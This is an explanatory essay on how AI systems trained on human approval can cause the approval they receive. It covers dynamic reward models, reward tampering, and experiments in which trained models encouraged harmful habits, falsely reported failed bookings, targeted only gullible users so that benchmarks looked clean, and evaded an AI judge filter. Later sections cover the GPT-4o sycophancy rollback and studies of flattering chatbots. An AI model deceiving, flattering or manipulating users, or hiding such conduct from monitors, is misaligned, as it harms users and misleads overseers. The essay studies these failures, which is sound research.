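# Distinguishing genuine approval from approval the system itself caused

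## How people's approval trains AI systems

Developers train AI assistants partly on human approval. People compare or rate an assistant's answers, and training makes answers like the ones they preferred more probable. The method suits goals that nobody can write down exactly, because most people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. A weakness is that an assistant rewarded for a user's satisfaction can earn more reward either by serving the user better or by making the user easier to satisfy. The second produces induced approval, which the user gives because the system's earlier actions changed their preferences, beliefs or mood.

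*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second way with a user called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her. Alice goes back to eating fast food and is content. Her high ratings are sincere, but the Alice who made the first request might find the outcome horrifying.

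### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. For Alice's assistant, the *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the conversation so far and her latest request. The *action* is the assistant's reply. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes that rule. After each action, the state changes, partly because of that action, and the system receives a *reward*, here a number representing how satisfied Alice is.

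Training aims at the *cumulative reward*, the sum over a run of steps:

$$R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward function. Because outcomes are partly random, the best policy is the one with the highest average sum. The *optimisation horizon* $H$ is the number of steps of future reward that count when training reinforces an action. Many systems also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further in the future they are.

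A hypothetical example shows how the horizon can change which policy scores higher. Suppose Alice rates her assistant out of ten every evening. If it encourages her to cook vegetables, she gives it a 6 each time. If it soothes her instead, she gives it a 4 on the first two evenings, because she notices that it has ignored her request, and a 9 every evening after that. Over three evenings, encouragement scores 18 and soothing scores 17. Over four, encouragement scores 24 and soothing scores 26, and soothing stays ahead at any longer horizon. The total counts a 9 for a better dinner the same as a 9 that Alice gives because she has stopped minding.

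Textbook examples rarely raise this difficulty. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the subject with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It learns by trial and error to heat the room when the room is cold. The thermostat can change the temperature but not the target, whereas Alice's assistant influences the person who sets the target.

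### From comparisons to a trained model

No instrument can measure how satisfied someone is with an essay or a piece of advice, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to predict what people will prefer. Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to continue text from the web. They first train it on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions.

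The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer, often on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers can also ask people to rate a single answer, say from one to five, but Lambert reports that they commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Before training, developers usually reduce even graded comparisons to one chosen answer and one rejected answer.

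From these pairs the developers train the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The standard version rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If the model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

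Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the probabilities.

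In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that score well but that people don't like. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose training method later work built on, and 31,000 for this final step. No person needs to read the answers produced in this step, because the reward model stands in for human judgement as it was when the labels were collected.

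*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers can repeat the process by refining the reward model with new human feedback on the updated language model, which improves the answers and the reward function together. One technical reason to do this is that preference data appear to work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. Lambert admits that there is little documented evidence for this, but early versions of Claude and Llama 2 both went through several rounds, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. In each new round, people judge a system that earlier judgements have already shaped, and some of them may have been using it between rounds.

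### Whose approval it is

Developers collect approval as feedback from evaluators, who may be paid raters or ordinary users. Raters and users relate to the system differently.

Paid raters follow a long document of priorities and awkward cases, agreed between the developer and a data company, and their labels arrive in weekly batches. A contract of around half a million dollars might run for six weeks. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models. These raters may have no personal stake in the question, but they can still change over a long shift. Standard practice nevertheless treats each comparison as independent of the rater's earlier ones.

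End users judge answers to their own questions. They may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, pick between two answers side by side, or keep using the product. Recommender systems have long relied on this last kind of signal, and Carroll and colleagues note that those trained by reinforcement learning generally equate reward with engagement, such as clicks. Users know better than any contractor whether the advice helped, but they have also spent weeks or months with the system, which may have flattered them or taught them things before they give feedback.

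Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with an open question in the field, which is whether someone other than the person who wrote a prompt should rate the answer. A separate rater would seem to help avoid sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth, because the flattery was not aimed at that rater. But waiting for an outside rater is impractical in a long conversation, where a preferred answer must be chosen at once for the conversation to continue.

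AI judges are a third source. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, gives its models a written "constitution" and uses those principles to judge outputs. One principle in Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* is to choose the response that most respects everyone's privacy. A judge with fixed parameters does not grow attached to an assistant over months of use, which removes one way an assistant could cause its own approval. But people still choose the judge's principles, and human preferences may have shaped its training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the latest models' training relies on human feedback and how much on AI feedback.

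Developers' own documents show that user feedback enters training, though they give few details. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI combines reward signals from several sources, and for that update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also tests candidate models on a small share of users before release and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. User approval was therefore both part of the reward and part of the evidence that the update was ready for release.

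More recent disclosures are broader and vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, if their privacy settings allow it, and on data that vendors and experienced professionals create. It does not specify whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings serve as a reward. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus. Anthropic may train on chats when users press a thumbs button or otherwise give permission, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.

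When a user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user gives feedback, for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* It unlinks this feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with that person's other chats. This protects privacy, but it probably also makes it hard to tell from the feedback alone whether a rating came from a newcomer or from someone whose standards had shifted over a year of daily use.

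### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

Most of this training process treats what people want as a single, unchanging function. This assumption comes partly from the problems around which reinforcement learning developed, such as games and industrial control, where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the method that the theory's guarantees that training will find a good policy depend on this consistency.

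Another reason comes from statistics. A review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. On that view, two people who disagree, or one person who contradicts herself, add noise to the measurement, and more labels will average the noise away. The view also has support from decision theory, where von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that one such function can describe anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms. Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling and afterwards, they depend on how the question looks on the screen, and on complex matters they can be circular.

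The assumption is also convenient. Developers can pay for labels once and train on them many times. And in the standard form of RLHF, each episode is a single step. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the next prompt doesn't depend on that answer. The calculation therefore leaves out any effect that this month's answers have on the person who will rate next month's.

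People's preferences can change when they use the system, which makes it unclear which of their labels to train on. In January, Alice sees two replies to a request for a burger, one that reminds her of her plan and one that tells her not to worry. She prefers the reminder. In April, after the assistant has spent three months soothing her, she sees the same pair and prefers the reply that tells her not to worry. If the developers train only on the January labels, they hold her to a view she no longer has, but if they train only on the April labels, they reward the assistant for having changed her mind. Pooling the labels doesn't solve the problem. With one vote each way, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when both replies have the same score, so the reward model scores them as if Alice were indifferent, even though she had a preference both times.

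Averaging works when errors are random and fall on both sides of the truth. Here the system under training shifts the labels in one direction, so more labels from April would only increase confidence in the estimate without correcting it. Fresh labels may not solve the problem either, because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, a person whom the system has already changed may ask for more of the same. The change can also happen within a single comparison. Raters usually choose after reading the answers, and by then an answer that flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out an awkward fact has already influenced them.

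People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Alice might have seen a new doctor in February, or decided after some thought that she had been too strict with herself. Her April label would be the same as if the assistant had changed her mind. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know what she would have chosen in April if the assistant had not influenced her views, and no stored comparison contains that.

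## What it means for a system to cause the approval it receives

A definition of induced approval has to compare what actually happened with a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the system's influence. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a change of mind that the assistant caused from one that Alice's doctor caused.

An evaluator's approval of an output counts as induced if the system changed how she judges, by affecting her preferences, beliefs or mood before she gave her judgement, and she would have approved less of the same output without that change. This includes changes caused by the output she is rating. The difference between her actual rating and the one she would have given without the change measures how much of the approval the system caused. If Alice gives a soothing reply a 9 in April, and would have given it a 4 without three months of soothing from the assistant,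 the assistant caused five of the nine points.

The output stays the same in this comparison and only the evaluator varies. Suppose the assistant learns to write better recipes and Alice's rating rises from 5 to 8. If she would have given the better recipe an 8 in January too, none of the rise is induced.

### A decision model in which the evaluator can change

The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), which combines states, actions and a single reward function with a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic reward MDP*, which has five parts:

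$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world and $A$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of *cognitive states* the evaluator can be in, and a cognitive state $\theta$ includes everything about her that affects how she judges an action. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state, because one action can change both. For example, when the assistant orders Alice a burger and tells her not to worry, a burger arrives and she feels less guilty. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so Alice can score the same event 4 in one cognitive state and 9 in another.

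Carroll and colleagues put preferences, beliefs and moods into a single variable, which is crude, but they have a practical reason. They treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her in her current state, and existing methods don't separate these things. Such a method could infer from a weak chess player's moves that he wants to lose. They grant that a full stomach or a corrected belief should generally not count as a change in what someone wants. But to leave such factors out, a developer would have to separate them from preferences, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this completely.

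An ordinary MDP could mathematically serve the same purpose, with $\theta$ as part of the state, but the natural way to score events in such a model is to have the evaluator judge each moment as she is at that moment. This assumes, without argument, which version of Alice has authority. In a dynamic reward MDP, any version of her can score any event. The definition of induced approval needs this freedom because it uses a score from a counterfactual Alice, the one who would have reached April without the assistant.

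### Influence and the baseline

Carroll and colleagues define the baseline with a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always takes a "do nothing" action, which they assume the system has. A person passes through a sequence of cognitive states, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over these sequences when the system does nothing, $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. The states can still change under this policy, because people see doctors, get older and argue with friends.

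A policy $\pi$ *influences* the evaluator if it changes this distribution:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy under it influences the evaluator. If at least one optimal policy does not influence her, the objective creates no such incentive, because a developer could choose that policy and still maximise the objective.

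This definition is broader than the usual idea of an incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the usual idea informally, saying that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues' definition also covers influence that doesn't increase reward. In their example, an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people, the objective has an influence incentive, even though changing people adds no reward. They chose the broad definition because accidental effects on people can also do harm. The instrumental control incentive, a narrower concept defined using causal diagrams, excludes such side effects.

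Influence can also lower approval. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender shows a user clickbait. He responds well at first but then becomes disillusioned with its recommendations. The recommender has influenced him, but his later ratings fall, so it has not induced approval.

The definitions depend on what counts as the system doing nothing. This is harder to specify for a recommender, which has to show something, than for an assistant, which can stay silent. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it by default, though they concede that this default is somewhat arbitrary. With a different default, the same recommendations could count as more or less influence.

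### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a user, Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories and doesn't want the system to show him any, even if he came to believe them. In his influenced state he believes them and always wants more. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. His scores are as follows.

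| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in the natural state and judges each step as he is at that step. The first piece of conspiracy content costs 100 points, and every later one earns 100. Over $H$ steps, a policy that always shows the content scores

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

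while doing nothing scores $10H$. After two steps, the totals are 0 for conspiracy content and 20 for doing nothing. After three steps they are 100 and 30, and the gap widens by 90 with each further step. From a horizon of three onwards, always showing the content is the best policy, so the objective has an influence incentive. At two steps, doing nothing is best and the incentive is absent, though lengthening or shortening the horizon has other effects in other examples.

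Over three steps Bob's ratings are −100, +100 and +100. Natural Bob would have rated each step −100, for a total of −300. Both positive ratings are therefore induced, and the system's influence raised each by 200 points. A developer who had only Bob's actual ratings might wrongly conclude that the system made one poor recommendation and then learned his taste.

Natural Bob and influenced Bob also disagree about which policy is best overall. Doing nothing is best if natural Bob scores every step, with $10H$ points, while showing conspiracy content throughout is best if influenced Bob does, with $100H$. A dynamic reward MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In a case like Bob's, "do what the user wants" is an incomplete instruction, because the developer must also decide whether to follow natural Bob's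 preferences or influenced Bob's.

The result depends on the numbers chosen for the example. Influence raises the total here because it makes Bob easier to please. If Bob instead gave everything −100 once influenced, the system could still turn him into a believer, but doing so would not raise the total at any horizon. The example proves that an objective of this kind can reward unwanted influence, but it is not evidence of how often real systems behave this way.

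A defender of the objective could argue that if influenced Bob really gets 100 points from each step, perhaps the system should influence him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument needs two disputed assumptions: that a person's good is the sum of their good at each moment, and that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob. They adopt the first for convenience and take no position on the second. Even someone who accepts both would need a way of learning rewards accurate enough to compare the two Bobs on one scale.

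Another reply is that natural Bob should have set a larger penalty if he minds so much about becoming a conspiracy theorist. He would have to rate the first piece of content below −800 for doing nothing to come out ahead over ten steps. But if natural Bob may adjust his score to get the result he wants, influenced Bob may too, and he can raise his own ratings to cancel the larger penalty. Natural Bob could then lower his score again, and so on without end.

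### Tampering, deception and skewed comparisons

A system can also get a high score without changing how anyone judges it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that interfere with the process that produces their reward. A system might alter the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains this program, or the information the program receives about the world. The paper gives the example of a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

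Tampering with the recorded score makes the record differ from the evaluator's opinion. If the assistant changed Alice's 4 to a 9 in the database, she would still say 4 when asked. After three months of soothing, she says 9, and the database is correct. Better security can prevent the false entry but not the change in Alice. Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" more widely. They would include a social media algorithm that alters its users' emotions to get more likes, if such algorithms do this as hypothesized. In that wide sense, induced approval is a kind of tampering in which the part of the reward process that the system alters is the person.

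Deception about a single output is harder to separate from induced approval. Suppose the assistant tells Alice that tonight's dinner has 500 calories when it has 900, and she gives it an 8. Her standards have not changed, and she would have given it a 3 if she had known the right number. But the lie gives her a false belief, and beliefs are part of $\theta$, so it changes her cognitive state in the dynamic reward MDP. A workable test is whether the change affects her other judgements, such as her rating of a different meal with an accurate label. If the assistant misled her only about tonight's dinner, she will rate the other meal as she always would have. If it has spent months persuading her that calories don't matter, her rating of the other meal will change too, and the assistant has induced her approval only in this second case.

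Repeated deception can pass this test, because false claims about particular answers can change how a person judges later ones. If the assistant keeps exaggerating how carefully it checks its facts, Alice may come to trust it and rate its later, honest answers more highly.

*An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs* argues that developers probably can't stop a system's outputs from affecting people's beliefs and still get useful feedback from those people. An evaluator who learned nothing from an answer would have no basis for rating it. Any usable definition of causing approval must therefore allow the system to inform her, which makes it harder to say when the system has gone beyond informing her and started to change her.

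A system can also affect which outputs people compare. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of someone who settles for another dish because pizza isn't an option, though they still prefer pizza. An AI that bakes dinner with someone has more ways to influence them, and may change the preference itself with a few remarks about how healthy or popular the dishes are.

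Language models supply the answers that raters compare, so they can skew the options in a similar way. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that when a model's biased answers are also its better ones, raters with unchanged standards prefer them, and training on those preferences can amplify the bias. A developer could expose this problem by showing the same raters equally good answers with and without the bias. This test fails for induced approval, because the raters would judge the new pairs by their altered standards.

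### Testing the definition on a tutor, a flatterer and a change that was coming anyway

Suppose an AI tutor teaches a pupil to enjoy poetry. In September she finds poems dull and would rate a lesson on a difficult sonnet 3 out of 10. By June, after months of reading with the tutor, she rates the same lesson 8. If she would still have rated it 3 without the tutor, the tutor caused five points of her approval, just as the assistant did with Alice. Many people would call the pupil's new taste an achievement. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

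An example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that the model's structure can't be used to narrow the definition to bad influence. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once the trainer has nudged her and she has more energy, she wants it to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and won't want it to. The actions, transitions and scores are the same as Bob's, and only the labels differ. Yet many people who object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would approve of getting Diana off the couch, although others would find the nudges paternalistic. A formula that takes only the scores and transitions as input must treat the two cases alike. "Induced" therefore describes where approval came from, and whether the influence was acceptable has to be judged separately.

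The tutor example also shows that the amount of approval counted as induced depends on the baseline. Without the AI, the pupil might have had no poetry lessons, or she might have had a good human teacher who would have given her the same taste by June. Five points of her rating are induced relative to having no lessons, but none are induced relative to having the teacher.

The definition covers only some flattery. If a user who already likes praise asks for comments on a business plan, receives compliments and presses thumbs-up, the system may have only satisfied an existing taste. His approval is a poor guide to the quality of the advice, but the system did not change how he judges. Flattery induces approval when it does change how he judges, for example by putting him in a good mood that makes him more generous to whatever he reads next, or by convincing him over several weeks that his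 plans rarely need criticism. In the second case, he may later give a low rating to an honest review he would once have found useful, and a high rating to an empty compliment.

The flatterer's motives don't matter to this test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Flattery might count as manipulation because the system hides what it is doing or harms the user. But a system can cause approval without any of these features. The tutor may tell the pupil openly that it hopes to change her taste, and she may benefit when it succeeds.

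In the last case, the user's views would have changed anyway. If Alice's new doctor persuaded her in February to be less strict about food, and the assistant made no difference, the change in her views is part of the natural reward evolution, and her April approval is not induced.

Timing can complicate this. Suppose Alice would have relaxed her diet in June without the assistant, but its soothing brought the change forward to April. Her approval of soothing replies is induced in April and May. From June onwards, she would have given the same ratings without the assistant, so they no longer count as induced. Or suppose the assistant changed her mind in February, when the doctor was about to change it in the same way on the same day. The definition measures the difference a system made to the outcome compared with the baseline, so by that measure the assistant had no influence, even though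 it is what persuaded her. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it is a problem for any account that defines a cause by what would have happened without it.

Because influence is a difference between probability distributions, it is also easier to establish for a group than for one person. If 30 of 100 users would come to prefer soothing replies without the assistant, and 50 do with it, then the assistant caused the change in at least 20 of those 50. It could have caused the change in all 50, if the 30 who would have changed without the assistant are among the users who did not change with it. A developer could therefore know both totals exactly and still not know whether the assistant induced a particular user's thumbs-up.

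## What happens when systems are trained on user approval

Alice and Bob are invented, so we need experiments to find out whether training produces induced approval in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the ratings came from simulated users.

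### Training on simulated users

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model held many conversations with another language model, which played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the first model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and used the retrained model in the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, an algorithm that works from single ratings and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Conversations lasted one or two turns, so the optimisation horizon was very short.

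The experiment had four settings. The last column applies the definition of induced approval to each.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do | Effect on the simulated evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful habit the user wants to indulge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence | None needed: the wish was already there |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | False belief about one booking |
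| Advice on a risky step | The user takes the step, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | Leave out the dangers | Better mood before later ratings |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views | None needed: the opinion was already there |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

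Only the risky-step setting clearly produces induced approval. There, the model's first reply leads the user to do something enjoyable, and the user's good mood raises the rating of a later reply. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic because it makes a harmful choice turn out well for the user. In the therapy and politics settings, the model learned what users already rewarded, and in the booking setting it deceived them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on approval leads models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses, but weaker evidence that it leads them to change evaluators.

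Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers also varied the share of simulated users who did. They described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had only those users reward harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. When 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even without an explicit statement that these users were gullible.

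This kind of targeting is hard to notice. A developer who sampled conversations at random would see sound advice in about 98 of every 100. The trained models often scored much the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2 per cent case there was no difference.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

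The second safeguard was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations it considered harmful before the model could learn from them. This helped more, though none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination, and the judge was worse at recognising this as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned from the borderline ones that got through and still became harmful.

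Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. The result does suggest that a developer who looked for openly hostile reasoning would usually find none.

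The results apply to real people only to the extent that the simulated ratings resemble theirs. The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation, so the 2 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate of how many such users exist. Their argument requires only that some do. As a partial check on simulated users in general, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had GPT-4o play each participant in an experiment where 530 people compared four chatbots. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same overall order as the people did. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the matching person's favourite only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Sycophancy raised a chatbot's ranking by a similar amount with both groups, which supports using simulated users for this question. However, the simulated users' conversations developed differently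 from human ones, so they are a poor guide to how a person would change over many turns.

### Training on real people's ratings

Simulations of this problem began with recommender systems. Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that could raise later engagement by first making its users' opinions more extreme, which they called user tampering. Wen and colleagues (2024) then studied language models with real people and found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead evaluators who have limited time into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions. Those evaluators were mistaken about particular answers, which is different from having their standards changed. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A user's own messages give the model much more information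 that it could exploit.

The later PRISM-X experiment used a larger and more varied group of evaluators. Kirk and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to answers from 21 language models in 2023. In 2025, they invited the raters back to talk to the original and trained versions without knowing which was which. The 530 who returned rated the trained versions four to six points higher on a 100-point scale. The trained versions were also half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale and more often presented themselves as a friend.

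People rewarded specificity as well as sycophancy. The trained versions showed more of both, and specificity predicted ratings about twice as strongly. Multiplying each trait's increase by its association with ratings gives a rough estimate of its contribution, about two points for specificity and one for sycophancy. These are correlations, so the true contributions could differ.

The raters in PRISM-X were real people, but the trained models could not have influenced the ratings they learned from, because people had given those ratings two years earlier to other models' answers. Training on approval can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when the model did not cause the approval, because people already like some flattery.

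The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

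Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in the small trial liked the model, so the company released it. It later called this the wrong decision. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

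OpenAI has not published any measurement of whether the update changed its users. The flattery was obvious within days, and users' existing taste for agreement is enough to explain the favourable ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

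### Conversations that change the people who rate them

Other researchers have studied how people respond to a flattering model. They measure how it affects participants' views and ask participants to rate it. The researchers set the model's behaviour themselves, so these ratings do not train it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Roughly half had a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest had one that disapproved. Afterwards, people with the endorsing chatbot considered themselves more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent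 higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

Two further experiments had similar results. In these, 1,605 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it, and read a single reply. Those told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but its effect on their judgement was no smaller.

One conversation therefore left the two groups with different views of their own conduct, and the flattered group approved more of the chatbot they had talked to. That is close to induced approval, but the experiment doesn't establish that the change in view caused the higher rating. Someone who arrived hoping for support could rate a supportive chatbot highly without changing their mind. To separate these explanations, both groups would have needed to rate the same replies afterwards. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot,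 because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Of the 1,364 participants, three groups discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group used no chatbot. The sycophantic group's preference for taking problems to friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, though they spent no less time with other people.

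Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the feeling can't have grown because the system was getting to know the participants. Something about the participants had changed, perhaps their expectations or the way they used the chatbot. But feeling understood was the only session rating that rose. If three weeks of flattery had made people generally easier to please, their session ratings of helpfulness should have risen too.

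A four-week trial found that one kind of approval fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They altered the model's internal activity to make it either seek a personal relationship with the user or avoid one. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

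The choice of approval signal therefore matters. A relationship-seeking model's advantage would shrink as users became familiar with it if the developer trained on ratings of how engaging each conversation was. Training on whether people came back might preserve or increase that advantage, because the relationship-seeking versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future.

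### When flattery does not persuade or please

Two studies from 2026 found weaker effects, or effects in the opposite direction. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), about 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

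When a flattering model gets better ratings than an accurate one, then, it need not have persuaded anyone.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a larger study with 1,500 participants. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. They first reported which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a deliberately more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would push the choices further apart.

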